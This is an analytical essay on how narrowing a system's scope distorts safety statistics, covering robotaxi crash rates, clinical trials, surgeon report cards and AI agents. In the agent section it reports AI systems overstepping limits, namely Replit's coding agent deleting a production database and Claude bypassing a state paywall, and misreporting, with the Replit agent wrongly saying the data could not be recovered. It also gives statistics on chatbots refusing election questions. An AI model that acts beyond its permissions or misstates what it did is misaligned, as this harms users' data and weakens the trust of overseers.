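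Even if the other doubts about the benchmark all applied at once, Waymo's cars would still have a little over 60% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This calculation leaves out the correction for unreported crashes and the reweighting, and assumes that a tenth of Waymo's miles were freeway miles with no injury crashes and that the storm estimate is right. These assumptions are deliberately unfair to Waymo, since the reweighting is well founded.

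Estimates for rarer outcomes are less certain. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on three crashes, compared with the 58 implied by the human benchmark. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. One more crash would lower the estimated reduction to 93%. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication, so a single late report could change the estimate by that much.

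A cut in scope can affect the figure for serious injury crashes more than the figure for all injury crashes. Suppose a pause kept Waymo's cars out of three injury crashes, all of them serious. Without the pause, the reduction in all injury crashes would have been 81.9% instead of 82.2%, while the reduction in serious ones would have been 90% instead of 95%.

The human benchmark is also less certain for rare outcomes. In San Francisco, reweighting raised the rate of serious-injury crashes by 47%, with a 90% interval from 32% to 65%. It raised the rate of fatal crashes by 10%, but the interval ran from a 12% decrease to a 34% increase, so the direction of the correction is unclear.

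The percentage for a single city can be almost meaningless. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles because it had none in either city. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, and an equally safe fleet would have roughly a one in 20,000 chance of having none.

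## What "safer than humans" means when the system's work is selected

Even a perfectly matched benchmark compares a system with people only on the work the system does. Someone who reads that robotaxis are safer than human drivers may also take this to mean that the city's roads have become safer, or that the cars could drive anywhere a person can. After a scope cut, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

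### Four claims

In the example with easy and hard miles, the system has 0.5 crashes per million easy miles and 4.0 per million hard miles, while human drivers have 1.0 and 2.0. The company has just dropped the hard miles, which made up 2 million of the 10 million total.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer within its current scope | The system's events and exposure since the cut, and a human benchmark matched to the same work | 0.5 crashes per million miles against 1.0, or 50% fewer |
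| Safer over a fixed workload | The system's rate in every stratum of that workload, including those it has left | 12 crashes against 12, so no difference |
| Safer for everyone's travel | The system's events on the work it kept, and the events of whoever does the rest | 8 crashes against 12, or 33% fewer |
| Able to do safely whatever humans do | Tests in every kind of situation that people manage, including those the system has never been allowed to enter | 4.0 crashes per million hard miles against 2.0, or twice as many |

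The 33% figure assumes that average human drivers take over the hard miles. They have four crashes there and the robotaxis have four on the easy miles, for a total of eight, compared with the 12 that human drivers would have had over all 10 million miles. The 58% figure compares the new rate of 0.5 with the old average of 1.2. It correctly describes how far the company's own crash rate fell from one year to the next, but it doesn't compare robotaxis with people on the same roads.

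Waymo's main claim is that its system is safer than the human driver population "in the same geographical areas where it operates". On the same web page, Waymo also writes that its cars are "already making roads safer" in those places. This second claim is broader because it covers everyone's travel, and crashes per robotaxi mile alone can't establish it.

### Where the dropped miles go

The whole-demand rate covers all the work people want done, whoever does it. To calculate it after a scope cut, an evaluator has to find out what happened to the trips the system stopped making. In the example, the possibilities look like this:

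| What happens to the 2 million hard miles | Crashes on those trips | Total crashes | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxis keep driving them | 8 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Average human drivers take them over | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Worse drivers take them over, with 5.0 crashes per million miles | 10 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Robotaxis make the same trips by detours of 3 million easy miles | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
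| Nobody makes the trips | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The company can report 0.5 after any of these cuts, although total crashes range from 4 to 14. The cut prevents crashes as long as the replacement drivers have fewer than 4.0 crashes per million hard miles, the system's own rate. Crashes fall further if nobody makes those trips, but then some people don't get home.

A company can also drop work that its system did better than people. Suppose the system's crash rate on hard miles had been 1.5 instead of 4.0. Before the cut, the robotaxis would have had seven crashes in total, three of them on hard miles. After the cut, human drivers would have four crashes on those hard miles, bringing the total to eight. The cut would cause one extra crash, yet the company's own rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

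Something like this may have happened when Waymo shut down in several cities in May 2026. Based on its lifetime record in Atlanta, each million miles shifted from Waymo's cars to average human drivers on typical days would add about 5.6 injury crashes. In a flash flood, Waymo's advantage might disappear, and a car that floats into a creek could drown its passengers, a risk that past injury crashes barely reflect. Stopping for the hours around a storm was therefore probably worthwhile, but a shutdown of several weeks, as in San Antonio, probably also shifted a lot of ordinary dry-weather driving to humans.

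Robotaxis can also add travel that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and whether this raises total crashes depends on the share of their miles that replace human driving. If a robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes per mile than the drivers it replaces, each mile it takes over prevents four times as many crashes as each additional mile causes, so total crashes rise only if that share is below one in five. Waymo argues that because it prevents more than 80% of crashes, it could cause a net increase only if it raised overall mileage by more than 80%. That threshold is wrong, because a small fleet that mostly carried people who would otherwise have taken the train could increase crashes with hardly any effect on overall traffic. For a service that resembles ride-hailing, as Waymo says its own does, the share is probably well above one in five, but the company would need to ask passengers how they would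 have travelled to confirm this.

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman prefers to measure deaths per head of population instead of deaths per mile, partly because cheap robotaxi rides may lead people to travel more. Koopman also objects to relying on any single total. In a deliberately extreme thought experiment, automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing. Few people would call that a success. The same reasoning can support a scope cut. When Waymo left the freeways, it spared road workers a particular danger, which may have justified the decision even if the total number of crashes didn't fall.

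### How clinical trials settle the question in advance

Drug researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug, often because it isn't working or makes them ill. If the researchers count only the patients who keep taking it, the drug can look better than it is.

ICH, an international council that writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, wants researchers to decide before a trial how their analysis will handle such patients. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) calls for an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to estimate. The description has to cover intercurrent events, which are events after treatment begins, such as stopping the drug, that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. A scope cut is much the same kind of event in a safety record.

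Under ICH's treatment policy strategy, researchers keep following patients who stop treatment and include their later results. The equivalent for robotaxis is to count every trip people request, including those someone else drives, which gives the 33%. Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what would have happened if those patients had not stopped. If the company had kept driving the hard miles with the same system, it would have had 12 crashes, the same number as human drivers.

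The European research network ECRIN lists three more of the guideline's strategies. One counts results only while patients are on the treatment, which is closest to the in-scope rate. Another, the composite strategy, can count stopping treatment as a bad outcome in itself, so every ride a company withdrew would count against it. The third restricts the question to a subgroup defined by the event, such as patients who would stay on the drug whichever treatment they got.

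No strategy of this kind can show that a system can do everything humans do. An estimand also specifies a target population, and a trial that enrols nobody over 80 provides no direct evidence about patients of that age.

The ICH guideline distinguishes between patients who stop the drug and patients who leave the study. Researchers can still find out what happened to patients who only stopped the drug. Similarly, when a robotaxi company drops a road, an evaluator could still search police records for crashes among the people who drive there instead. The system's own results on that road are more like measurements after a patient's death, which the guideline says do not exist.

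Waymo publishes detailed definitions of the crashes it counts, but its safety page contains no rule for rides it withdraws. Such a rule is hard to write in advance, because a company that knew which failure was coming would presumably fix it. EIWG (2025), a working group on the use of estimands, reports that some people see an advantage in the treatment policy strategy because it can cover events nobody has identified, whereas the other strategies require events to be specified. Similarly, a company that committed to a whole-demand rate wouldn't have to predict its next scope cut.

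People already compare robotaxis with drug trials, but usually without considering how researchers count patients who stop treatment. In December 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quoted two such comparisons with opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon argued that doctors end a trial early when a treatment is overwhelmingly successful, and that cities should therefore expand robotaxis quickly. A writer with a book on automated driving objected that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Both comparisons overlook that a patient who does badly and stops treatment normally stays in the group to which the researchers assigned them, whereas a road on which robotaxis do badly can drop out of their later record.

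### Where the argument from a lower rate fails

People who take a lower rate after a cut as proof of a safer system rarely spell out the argument. To support all four claims, it would need these premises:

1. The system's event rate fell after the cut.
2. The rate could fall only if the system became better at the work it still does.
3. A system that is better at the work it still does is also better over everything it used to do.
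4. Whoever does the dropped work now does it at least as safely as the system did.
5. A system with such a good record could do the dropped work safely too.

In the example, the rate fell from 1.2 to 0.5, but the system drives the easy miles exactly as it did before. The fall is therefore no evidence of better driving, and the second premise is false. The claim that the system is safer than humans within its current scope still holds, because it depends on comparing 0.5 with 1.0, not on whether the system improved.

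A claim about a fixed workload can be wrong even if the software has improved. Suppose a repair lowers the rate on easy miles from 0.5 to 0.4 crashes per million but leaves the rate on hard miles unchanged. The company's published rate is now 67% lower than before the cut, but over the original 10 million miles the system would have 11.2 crashes instead of 12, only 7% fewer. It is a mistake to assume that a gain on one kind of road carries over to another where the cars failed for different reasons.

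Whether everyone's travel has become safer depends on the replacement drivers, whose safety the system's own crash rate doesn't measure. In the example, they crash less often than the system on hard miles, so travel has become safer even though nobody has improved the software. With the worse drivers, who have 5.0 crashes per million miles, the fourth premise is false, and so is the claim that everyone's travel has become safer.

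The last premise, that a good record shows what a system could do elsewhere, is close to an argument Waymo makes. On whether automated cars can handle everything people handle in a lifetime of driving, the company writes that its crash rates would not be so low if its system couldn't handle many of those situations. This is a good argument for the situations Waymo mentions, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, because its cars encounter them regularly. It doesn't work for flooded roads or closed freeway lanes, because Waymo tries to keep its cars away from them and the failures there have rarely been crashes.

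Waymo has some evidence that depends less on where its cars currently drive. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its system would have done. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But people had failed in all of these situations. To show that its cars can do whatever humans do, Waymo would also have to test situations in which people usually succeed, such as stopping at the edge of a flooded road and turning round.

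### The case for cutting anyway

A scope cut can still be the safest decision available. In the example, it reduced total crashes from 12 to 8 overnight, which a software team might have needed months to achieve. Engineering Ethics Blog (2026) defended Waymo's flood shutdowns on these grounds, arguing that engineers should treat narrow escapes as seriously as accidents and that Waymo "did the right thing" by giving up revenue to gain time for a solution. TTNews reported that Waymo described its freeway pause in May as a chance to "integrate recent technical learnings" into its software.

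Careful people limit their own work too. Someone who sees badly in the dark may stop driving at night, and many drivers stay home in a storm. The human benchmark is therefore selected too, since it includes only the trips people decided to make. It would be odd to require a robotaxi to prove it is safe in weather that a sensible taxi driver would refuse to drive in.

A safety claim limited to the current scope is often the one people need. A passenger crossing Phoenix on ordinary streets wants to know how safe the car is on those streets and doesn't need to know how it handles a freeway work zone. A city deciding whether to let an existing service continue has a similar need, as long as the operating scope stays the same.

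Koopman, one of Waymo's most persistent critics, has himself called for a scope cut. After dozens of incidents in which Waymos failed to stop properly for school buses, he argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it had a better design. Its cars would then have avoided stopped buses where possible and shut down safely if they met one.

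In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), Koopman argued that Waymo's narrower restrictions haven't worked. Koopman listed floods, school buses and freeway work zones as problems for which Waymo had introduced a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents. The lesson for other companies was that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice".

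The Atlanta flood incident and the Bay Area work-zone entries are good examples of this, because both came after Waymo had introduced narrower restrictions. School buses are a poor example, because Waymo responded with a software update and its cars kept driving near buses. A broad restriction is easier to enforce than a narrow one, but it leaves more ordinary driving to people. Koopman's proposal for school buses is narrow and might have failed in the same way, although bus timetables could make the buses easier to avoid.

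The edge of the permitted area can be dangerous too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Miami passenger's report that construction led their Waymo to the edge of its geofence, where it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. Several cars swerved around it during the 45 minutes before a tow truck came. Nobody crashed, but if a driver had hit the stopped car, the scope limit would have caused the crash.

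### Surgeons' report cards

If people judge a company by a rate that covers only the work it accepts, the company has a reason to turn down difficult work. The best evidence of how this can go wrong comes from heart surgery.

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon often knows things about a patient that aren't in the state's database. A surgeon could therefore get a better adjusted rate without operating any better, by declining patients who were sicker than the database showed. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of these report cards.

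Early studies, mostly of New York, found that care had improved dramatically, but they followed only patients who had bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked at heart-attack patients, a group surgeons couldn't choose, because nearly everyone who survives the first moments of a heart attack ends up in hospital. The study used Medicare records of about 1.77 million elderly heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994, along with about 970,000 elderly patients who had bypass surgery. It compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the changes in other states.

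| Outcome | Estimated effect of the report cards |
| --- | --- |
| Illness of bypass patients, judged by their hospital use in the previous year | 4% to 5% lower |
| Deaths within a year among bypass patients | About 1 percentage point lower |
| Deaths within a year among all heart-attack patients | 0.45 points higher, which could be chance |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, among heart-attack patients already in hospital the year before | About 2.1 points higher |
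| The same, among other heart-attack patients | 0.2 points lower |

After the report cards were introduced, surgeons performed more bypasses on heart-attack patients, but the whole increase was among the less ill. Survival improved among bypass patients but not among heart-attack patients as a whole, and the sicker heart-attack patients did worse.

Some of the sorting was beneficial. In the two states, teaching hospitals began treating sicker heart-attack patients on average. Their bypass patients were about as sick as before, while bypass patients at other hospitals were healthier than before. If teaching hospitals are better at treating difficult cases, this resembles the robotaxi company that leaves its hard miles to better drivers.

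The study documents what happened better than it explains why. The death rate after bypass surgery fell by about a percentage point even among patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Either surgeons were selecting patients by signs that Medicare records don't contain, or some of the improvement was real, as the earlier studies had concluded. Lost operations alone also don't easily explain the harm to sicker patients. Per 100 patients, they had about 1.5 to 1.7 fewer angioplasties (the other main way of reopening blocked arteries) and roughly the same number of bypasses, yet about 2.1 more came back with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals also delayed treatment and became more cautious in ways the data don't show.

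The results cover at most the first four years of the report cards, and the researchers warned against concluding that all such schemes are harmful. They suggested that states could report on everyone with a particular illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. Patients would then count even if a surgeon declined to operate on them. The equivalent for robotaxis is to count by trips requested.

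Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke, which found that providers both selected patients and improved quality when report cards were public. If that finding holds, ending publication would remove a reason to improve as well as a reason to avoid hard cases.

There is no evidence that Waymo cut its operating scope to improve its statistics. The flood and freeway failures hardly affected its crash rates, and the pauses cost it money. But a matched benchmark, like the states' adjustment for illness, corrects only for what the analyst can see. A company under more pressure than Waymo could exploit this weakness by quietly avoiding difficult turns.

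### When the scope grows again

A company usually intends to bring the dropped work back and add more. If the company in the example returned to its hard miles with the same software, its rate would rise from 0.5 to 1.2. Anyone who approved the expansion based on the 0.5 would have underestimated the rate by more than half.

Koopman warns that every software update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can make past data a worse guide to the future. Waymo is more optimistic. It uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a new version is ready, and regards its crash record as a check on that process. It says good results so far build confidence that the process will yield similar results in new areas.

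Waymo's history partly supports both views. As it expanded to new cities, its injury rate stayed well below the human benchmark in all five areas where it publishes results, so its record on surface streets has carried over reasonably well to other surface streets. Freeways were a different kind of expansion. In January 2026, Waymo asked California's utilities commission in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to approve an updated passenger safety plan in connection with a larger operational design domain. By May its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes, a failure that its record on city streets could not rule out.

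Growth within the same scope also causes trouble. Koopman writes in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that every tenfold increase in a fleet turns another batch of oddities into real problems. This can happen even if the risk per mile stays the same. A small fleet might take years to encounter a failure that occurs once in 50 million miles, while a fleet driving 5 million miles a week can expect one every ten weeks. But some harm does grow faster than mileage. A dozen robotaxis that stall in the same storm can block an ambulance, where a single stalled one would be a nuisance, and a rate measured when the fleet was small won't include that harm.

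## Withdrawn features, refusals and rerouting in AI agents

Developers also cut the operating scope of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account. This can be even quicker than taking cars off a freeway, since one settings change can remove a tool for every user at once. The overall failure rate is calculated the same way as for cars, but agents have no built-in measure of use like mileage, so an evaluator first has to decide what to count as exposure.

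### Tasks, sessions and actions

Suppose an agent gets 10,000 tasks in a month. Of these, 9,000 are routine, such as summarising a document, and 0.1% of them end in harm to the user. The other 1,000 need permission to delete files or send payments, and 2% of those end in harm.

(9,000 × 0.1% + 1,000 × 2%) ÷ 10,000 = (9 + 20) ÷ 10,000 = 0.29%

The developer then withdraws the deletion and payment rights. The agent now does only the 9,000 routine tasks, and its rate falls by 66%, to 0.1%. The model is unchanged, so the whole drop is a composition effect.

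Other measures of exposure give different results. Suppose the 10,000 tasks came in 4,000 sessions, each with at least one routine task, and all 20 harms came from the agent's 5,000 deletions and payments.

| Harms divided by | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks carried out | 29 ÷ 10,000 = 0.29% | 9 ÷ 9,000 = 0.10% | −66% |
| Tasks requested | 29 ÷ 10,000 = 0.29% | 9 ÷ 10,000 = 0.09% | −69% |
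| Sessions | 29 ÷ 4,000 = 0.73% | 9 ÷ 4,000 = 0.23% | −69% |
| Deletions and payments (only the harms they caused) | 20 ÷ 5,000 = 0.40% | 0 ÷ 0 | No rate |

Dividing failures by tasks requested counts every refusal as a task the agent completed safely. An analyst can easily do this by accident if the log lists refused requests with the others. Dividing by deletions and payments is best for judging how safely the agent deletes and pays, but it gives no rate once the agent stops doing either, as with Cruise's count of left turns.

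Task length also affects the rate of harm per task. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a task with *n* actions goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which is about 0.2% for 20 actions and 2% for 200. A developer who shortens the agent's tasks from 200 actions to 20 could therefore cut the rate per task by about 90% without making any action safer. Letting the agent work for longer would raise the rate even if each action stayed as safe as before.

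Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, not a correction to add afterwards. They also warn that exposure data may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. For example, a developer that logged tasks but not deletions can't calculate a rate per deletion after an accident.

### Six ways to cut an agent's scope

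A robotaxi barred from a road doesn't drive on it, but by the time a restriction applies to software, the user has already made a request that the software has to handle somehow.

| Form of cut | What happens to the request | How the record can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed tool | The agent does part of the task or none of it | A half-finished task may count as a success |
| Blocked task type | A fixed message replaces the answer | Errors on that topic fall to zero |
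| Refusal | The model declines case by case | The limit moves with the user's wording |
| Rerouting | Another model answers | The first model's record omits any harm |
| Human approval | The agent proposes an action and a person decides | Harm that someone approved may count as the user's mistake |
| Restricted access | Only selected users get the feature | Those users may be more careful or try harder tasks |

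Google used the second form in 2024, when it restricted election answers in its Gemini chatbot. TechCrunch reported that questions about parties, candidates or politicians returned a preset message. There was good reason to be cautious, since in a test that year, described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most testers rated about half of the AI models' answers inaccurate.

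*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more open to questions about the midterm elections. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), 84% of Gemini's answers to ordinary voting questions in English were accurate and complete. The other 16% had some flaw, whereas a preset message can't contain a wrong deadline. Someone who counted only bad answers could therefore conclude that Gemini had become worse since 2024.

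Human approval can reduce harm without taking any tasks away from the agent. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the 1,000 risky tasks but makes users confirm each deletion or payment, and they catch 15 of the 20 harmful ones. The total falls from 29 harms to 14, or 0.14% of all 10,000 tasks. This is a real improvement, but it comes from the users' checks and may fade once they start clicking "yes" without reading. If the developer also classifies the remaining five harms as user error, the published rate is 0.09%, lower than if it had withdrawn the agent's rights to delete and pay.

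Public statements are often too vague to show whether a company narrowed a system's scope or repaired the fault. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, had bypassed a paywall on a Georgia state website to get vote counts. The company had since added "mitigations to block these kinds of actions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026). These could include a filter on certain web requests, which is a scope cut, or further training to respect paywalls, which is closer to a repair. Outsiders also can't tell how much legitimate work the mitigations prevent.

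### Coverage and risk

Machine learning researchers study the same trade-off under the name selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper in which Chow derived the best rule for declining when both errors and rejections are penalized.

Two quantities describe such a model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines them for *N* questions, of which the model answers *C* correctly and *E* wrongly:

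coverage = (*C* + *E*) ÷ *N*

risk = *E* ÷ (*C* + *E*)

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the usual setup, the model gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those below a threshold. As *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains, moving the threshold through its whole range traces a risk–coverage curve. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores track accuracy, also lowers risk.

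If harm counts as the error, the agent in the example has a risk of 0.29% at full coverage and 0.10% at 90% coverage. If the developer had rejected a tenth of the tasks at random, the expected risk would have stayed at 0.29%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses random rejection as its baseline. Any improvement over that baseline comes from choosing the right tasks to reject.

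Now suppose a rival agent causes harm in 0.05% of routine tasks and 1.5% of deletion and payment tasks, and keeps doing both.

| | First agent | Rival agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk at 90% coverage (routine tasks only) | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 0.29% | 0.195% |
| Coverage on offer | 90% | 100% |
| Published rate | 0.10% | 0.195% |

The rival is safer at both kinds of task, yet its published rate is nearly twice as high. A customer who relied on the published rates would choose the more dangerous agent. Comparing both agents at 90% coverage, or both at 100%, avoids this error.

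Researchers run into this problem when they compare different ways of getting a model to abstain. A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage and one risk, while a model with a confidence threshold has a coverage and a risk for each threshold setting. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the threshold until both models have the same coverage before comparing their risks. Most commercial agents resemble the model trained to abstain, because outsiders see only the coverage the developer has chosen.

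Where the full curve is available, researchers often summarise it by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. For a finite test, they sort the answers by confidence, calculate the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average the results. Suppose a model's five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

(0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 5 = 0.197

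With perfect confidence scores, both errors would come last and the area would be 0.130. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the excess over this ideal, which is 0.067 in this example. A curve can be good because the model makes few errors or because it gives low confidence to the errors it makes, and the excess separates these two reasons.

A drawback of using the area under the curve to judge products is that it gives equal weight to coverage levels at which nobody would use the system, such as when an agent refuses 80% of its tasks. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage, while *When should we trust the annotation?* reports the coverage a system can reach at a chosen level of risk. Either measure is probably more useful to a customer than the area, especially when two curves cross.

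A single score can also combine risk and coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives a correct answer 1 − τ points, subtracts τ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining, where τ is between 0 and 1. At a fixed τ, the average score is

coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

A system that always abstains scores zero, and its risk is undefined. In the agent example, the scores before and after the cut are equal when τ is 0.98. At that value, one harm cancels out 49 safe tasks. The 1,000 tasks that the developer withdrew had the same ratio, with 980 safe and 20 harmful. Withdrawing the rights is therefore worthwhile if a typical harm is worse than losing 49 completed tasks. A wrong payment of $50,000 could easily be that bad, but a deleted draft probably isn't.

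All these calculations treat every error as equally bad and assume someone knows the right answer to every question, including those the model declined. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a company has none for the tasks its agent no longer accepts.

### Replit and the production database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database during a 12-day experiment by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The data belonged to a demo app, and Lemkin recovered it, although the agent had said this was impossible.

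Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. Fortune (2025) lists an automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. Only the separation narrows the agent's scope for all users. Rollback limits the damage after a deletion, and the planning mode lets users narrow the scope themselves. Masad wrote, as quoted in The Stack, that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically".

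The separation is still in place. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it only through a copy. The agent should therefore no longer delete any production databases directly, whether the model has become more or less careful.

The agent can still affect the production database indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and Replit applies structural changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. But users can approve changes they don't understand, and many people use an agent like this because they don't write code. According to Replit's documentation, if a user renames a table and doesn't confirm the renaming when asked, the data is lost. To find out whether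 the new arrangement is safer, an evaluator would need to know how many publications changed a database's structure and how many of those destroyed data the user wanted.

The documentation contains neither figure, nor any count of incidents or tasks. There was no count of tasks to compare the original failure with, either. It became known because Lemkin posted about it, so nobody can infer from it how often the agent deleted other people's data. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem, but even a thorough account of one deletion wouldn't show how often deletions happened.

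Removing the agent's direct write access to the production database can still be reasonable. Many companies restrict their human programmers in the same way. Unlike Waymo's freeway pause, this restriction can be permanent, because the agent can do most of its job without that access.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple withdrew its AI notification summaries from one category of apps and left them running in the rest. The feature combined several notifications into a short summary, and in December 2024 it summarized BBC alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. It also garbled headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

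The Star's *Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications* (2025) reports that on January 16, 2025, Apple disabled AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps, less than six months after it began rolling out its AI features. Apple called the suspension temporary and promised improvements in a later update. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics. The italics mark the summaries as AI-generated, which may prevent some misunderstandings but doesn't make them more accurate.

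News was also the category in which outsiders were most likely to notice mistakes. A false headline appears beside a publisher's logo on many phones at once, and the publisher has good reason to complain. If the AI misreads a personal message, only one person sees the mistake and probably doesn't report it. Suppose news made up 5% of summaries and 80% of complaints, with the same error rate in every category. Dropping news would then reduce complaints by 80% without changing the error rate.

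Apple's statement did not give an error rate or the share of summaries affected. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, demanded that the feature stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, which no test could show. By the calculation Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, 30,000 consecutive news summaries without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 1 in 10,000. For a feature on millions of phones, that could still mean false headlines every day.

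### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Claude Fable 5 before the public had used it. In its launch statement of June 9, 2026, the company said that separate AI classifiers would check requests for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities to train another one), Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer instead. Selected organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

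This restriction was a precaution, not a response to a failure. Fable had no public record of answering such requests, so the restriction couldn't lower its failure rate. It could still mislead anyone who compared models. In a partner's test, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests about planning cyberattacks or writing exploits. That result describes Fable together with its classifiers and isn't evidence that the underlying model was less willing or able to help. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* points out that without the safeguards, Fable would have the same hacking capabilities as Mythos.

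Unlike Apple and Replit in the statements above, Anthropic published a coverage figure. More than 95% of Fable sessions in its early data involved no fallback to Opus. But a session can contain many requests, so this figure doesn't give the share of requests that Fable answered. Suppose every session has 20 requests and exactly 5% of sessions include a fallback. Fable then answered 99.75% of all requests if each of those sessions sent only one request to Opus, and 95% if they sent all 20.

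Average coverage also hides large differences between users. Anthropic said that Fable would fall back to Opus on most requests about biology and chemistry, while someone planning a holiday would hardly ever have been switched. The company admitted that the safeguards were broader than ideal and would catch harmless requests, and promised to narrow them. When it does, coverage will rise, and the added requests will be riskier than Fable's current average, even if most are harmless.

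Rerouting makes it harder to say which system an evaluation measured. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable can be set either to refuse flagged requests or to hand them over to Opus. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, but Anthropic ran these tests with flagged requests blocked outright. With the handover, a user's risk depends partly on what Opus does with the flagged request. Opus is worse at hacking, which reduces the risk, but a partner found its safeguards less robust than Fable's. A safety figure for the whole service would have to include the answers from Opus.

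It also matters whether the tester knows about the switch, because hidden rerouting makes coverage look like 100% from the outside and nobody can correct for it. Two days after the launch, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for safeguards that altered Fable's responses to suspected distillation without notice. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations, since they would record the degraded answers as Fable's normal work. Anthropic agreed to make the fallback to Opus visible in these cases too.

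The launch statement gives the 95% figure but no rate of harm in ordinary use, which is natural on the first day. Later reports will need both. If Anthropic reported fewer harmful answers per million sessions, an evaluator would need to know whether Fable was still answering the same share of requests.

### Voting answers and the choice of interface

Outsiders who can't see a company's usage data can still calculate an error rate by asking the questions themselves, because they know how many they asked. Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was one in three for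 Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Gardner also reports that when the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the results were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. These figures imply approximate coverage of 68% in Spanish and 86% in English.

The answers Spanish speakers do get also seem to be worse. In June, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 18% of Spanish answers and 12% of English ones were outdated or inaccurate. If those rates applied to the answers given in the October test, 100 questions would produce about 12 wrong answers in Spanish and 10 in English. The Spanish error rate would be 50% higher per answer given but only 19% higher per question asked, because the chatbots left more Spanish questions unanswered.

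The results of such tests may also depend on how testers access the models. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models, and caution that these interfaces may lack the election safeguards in the consumer products.

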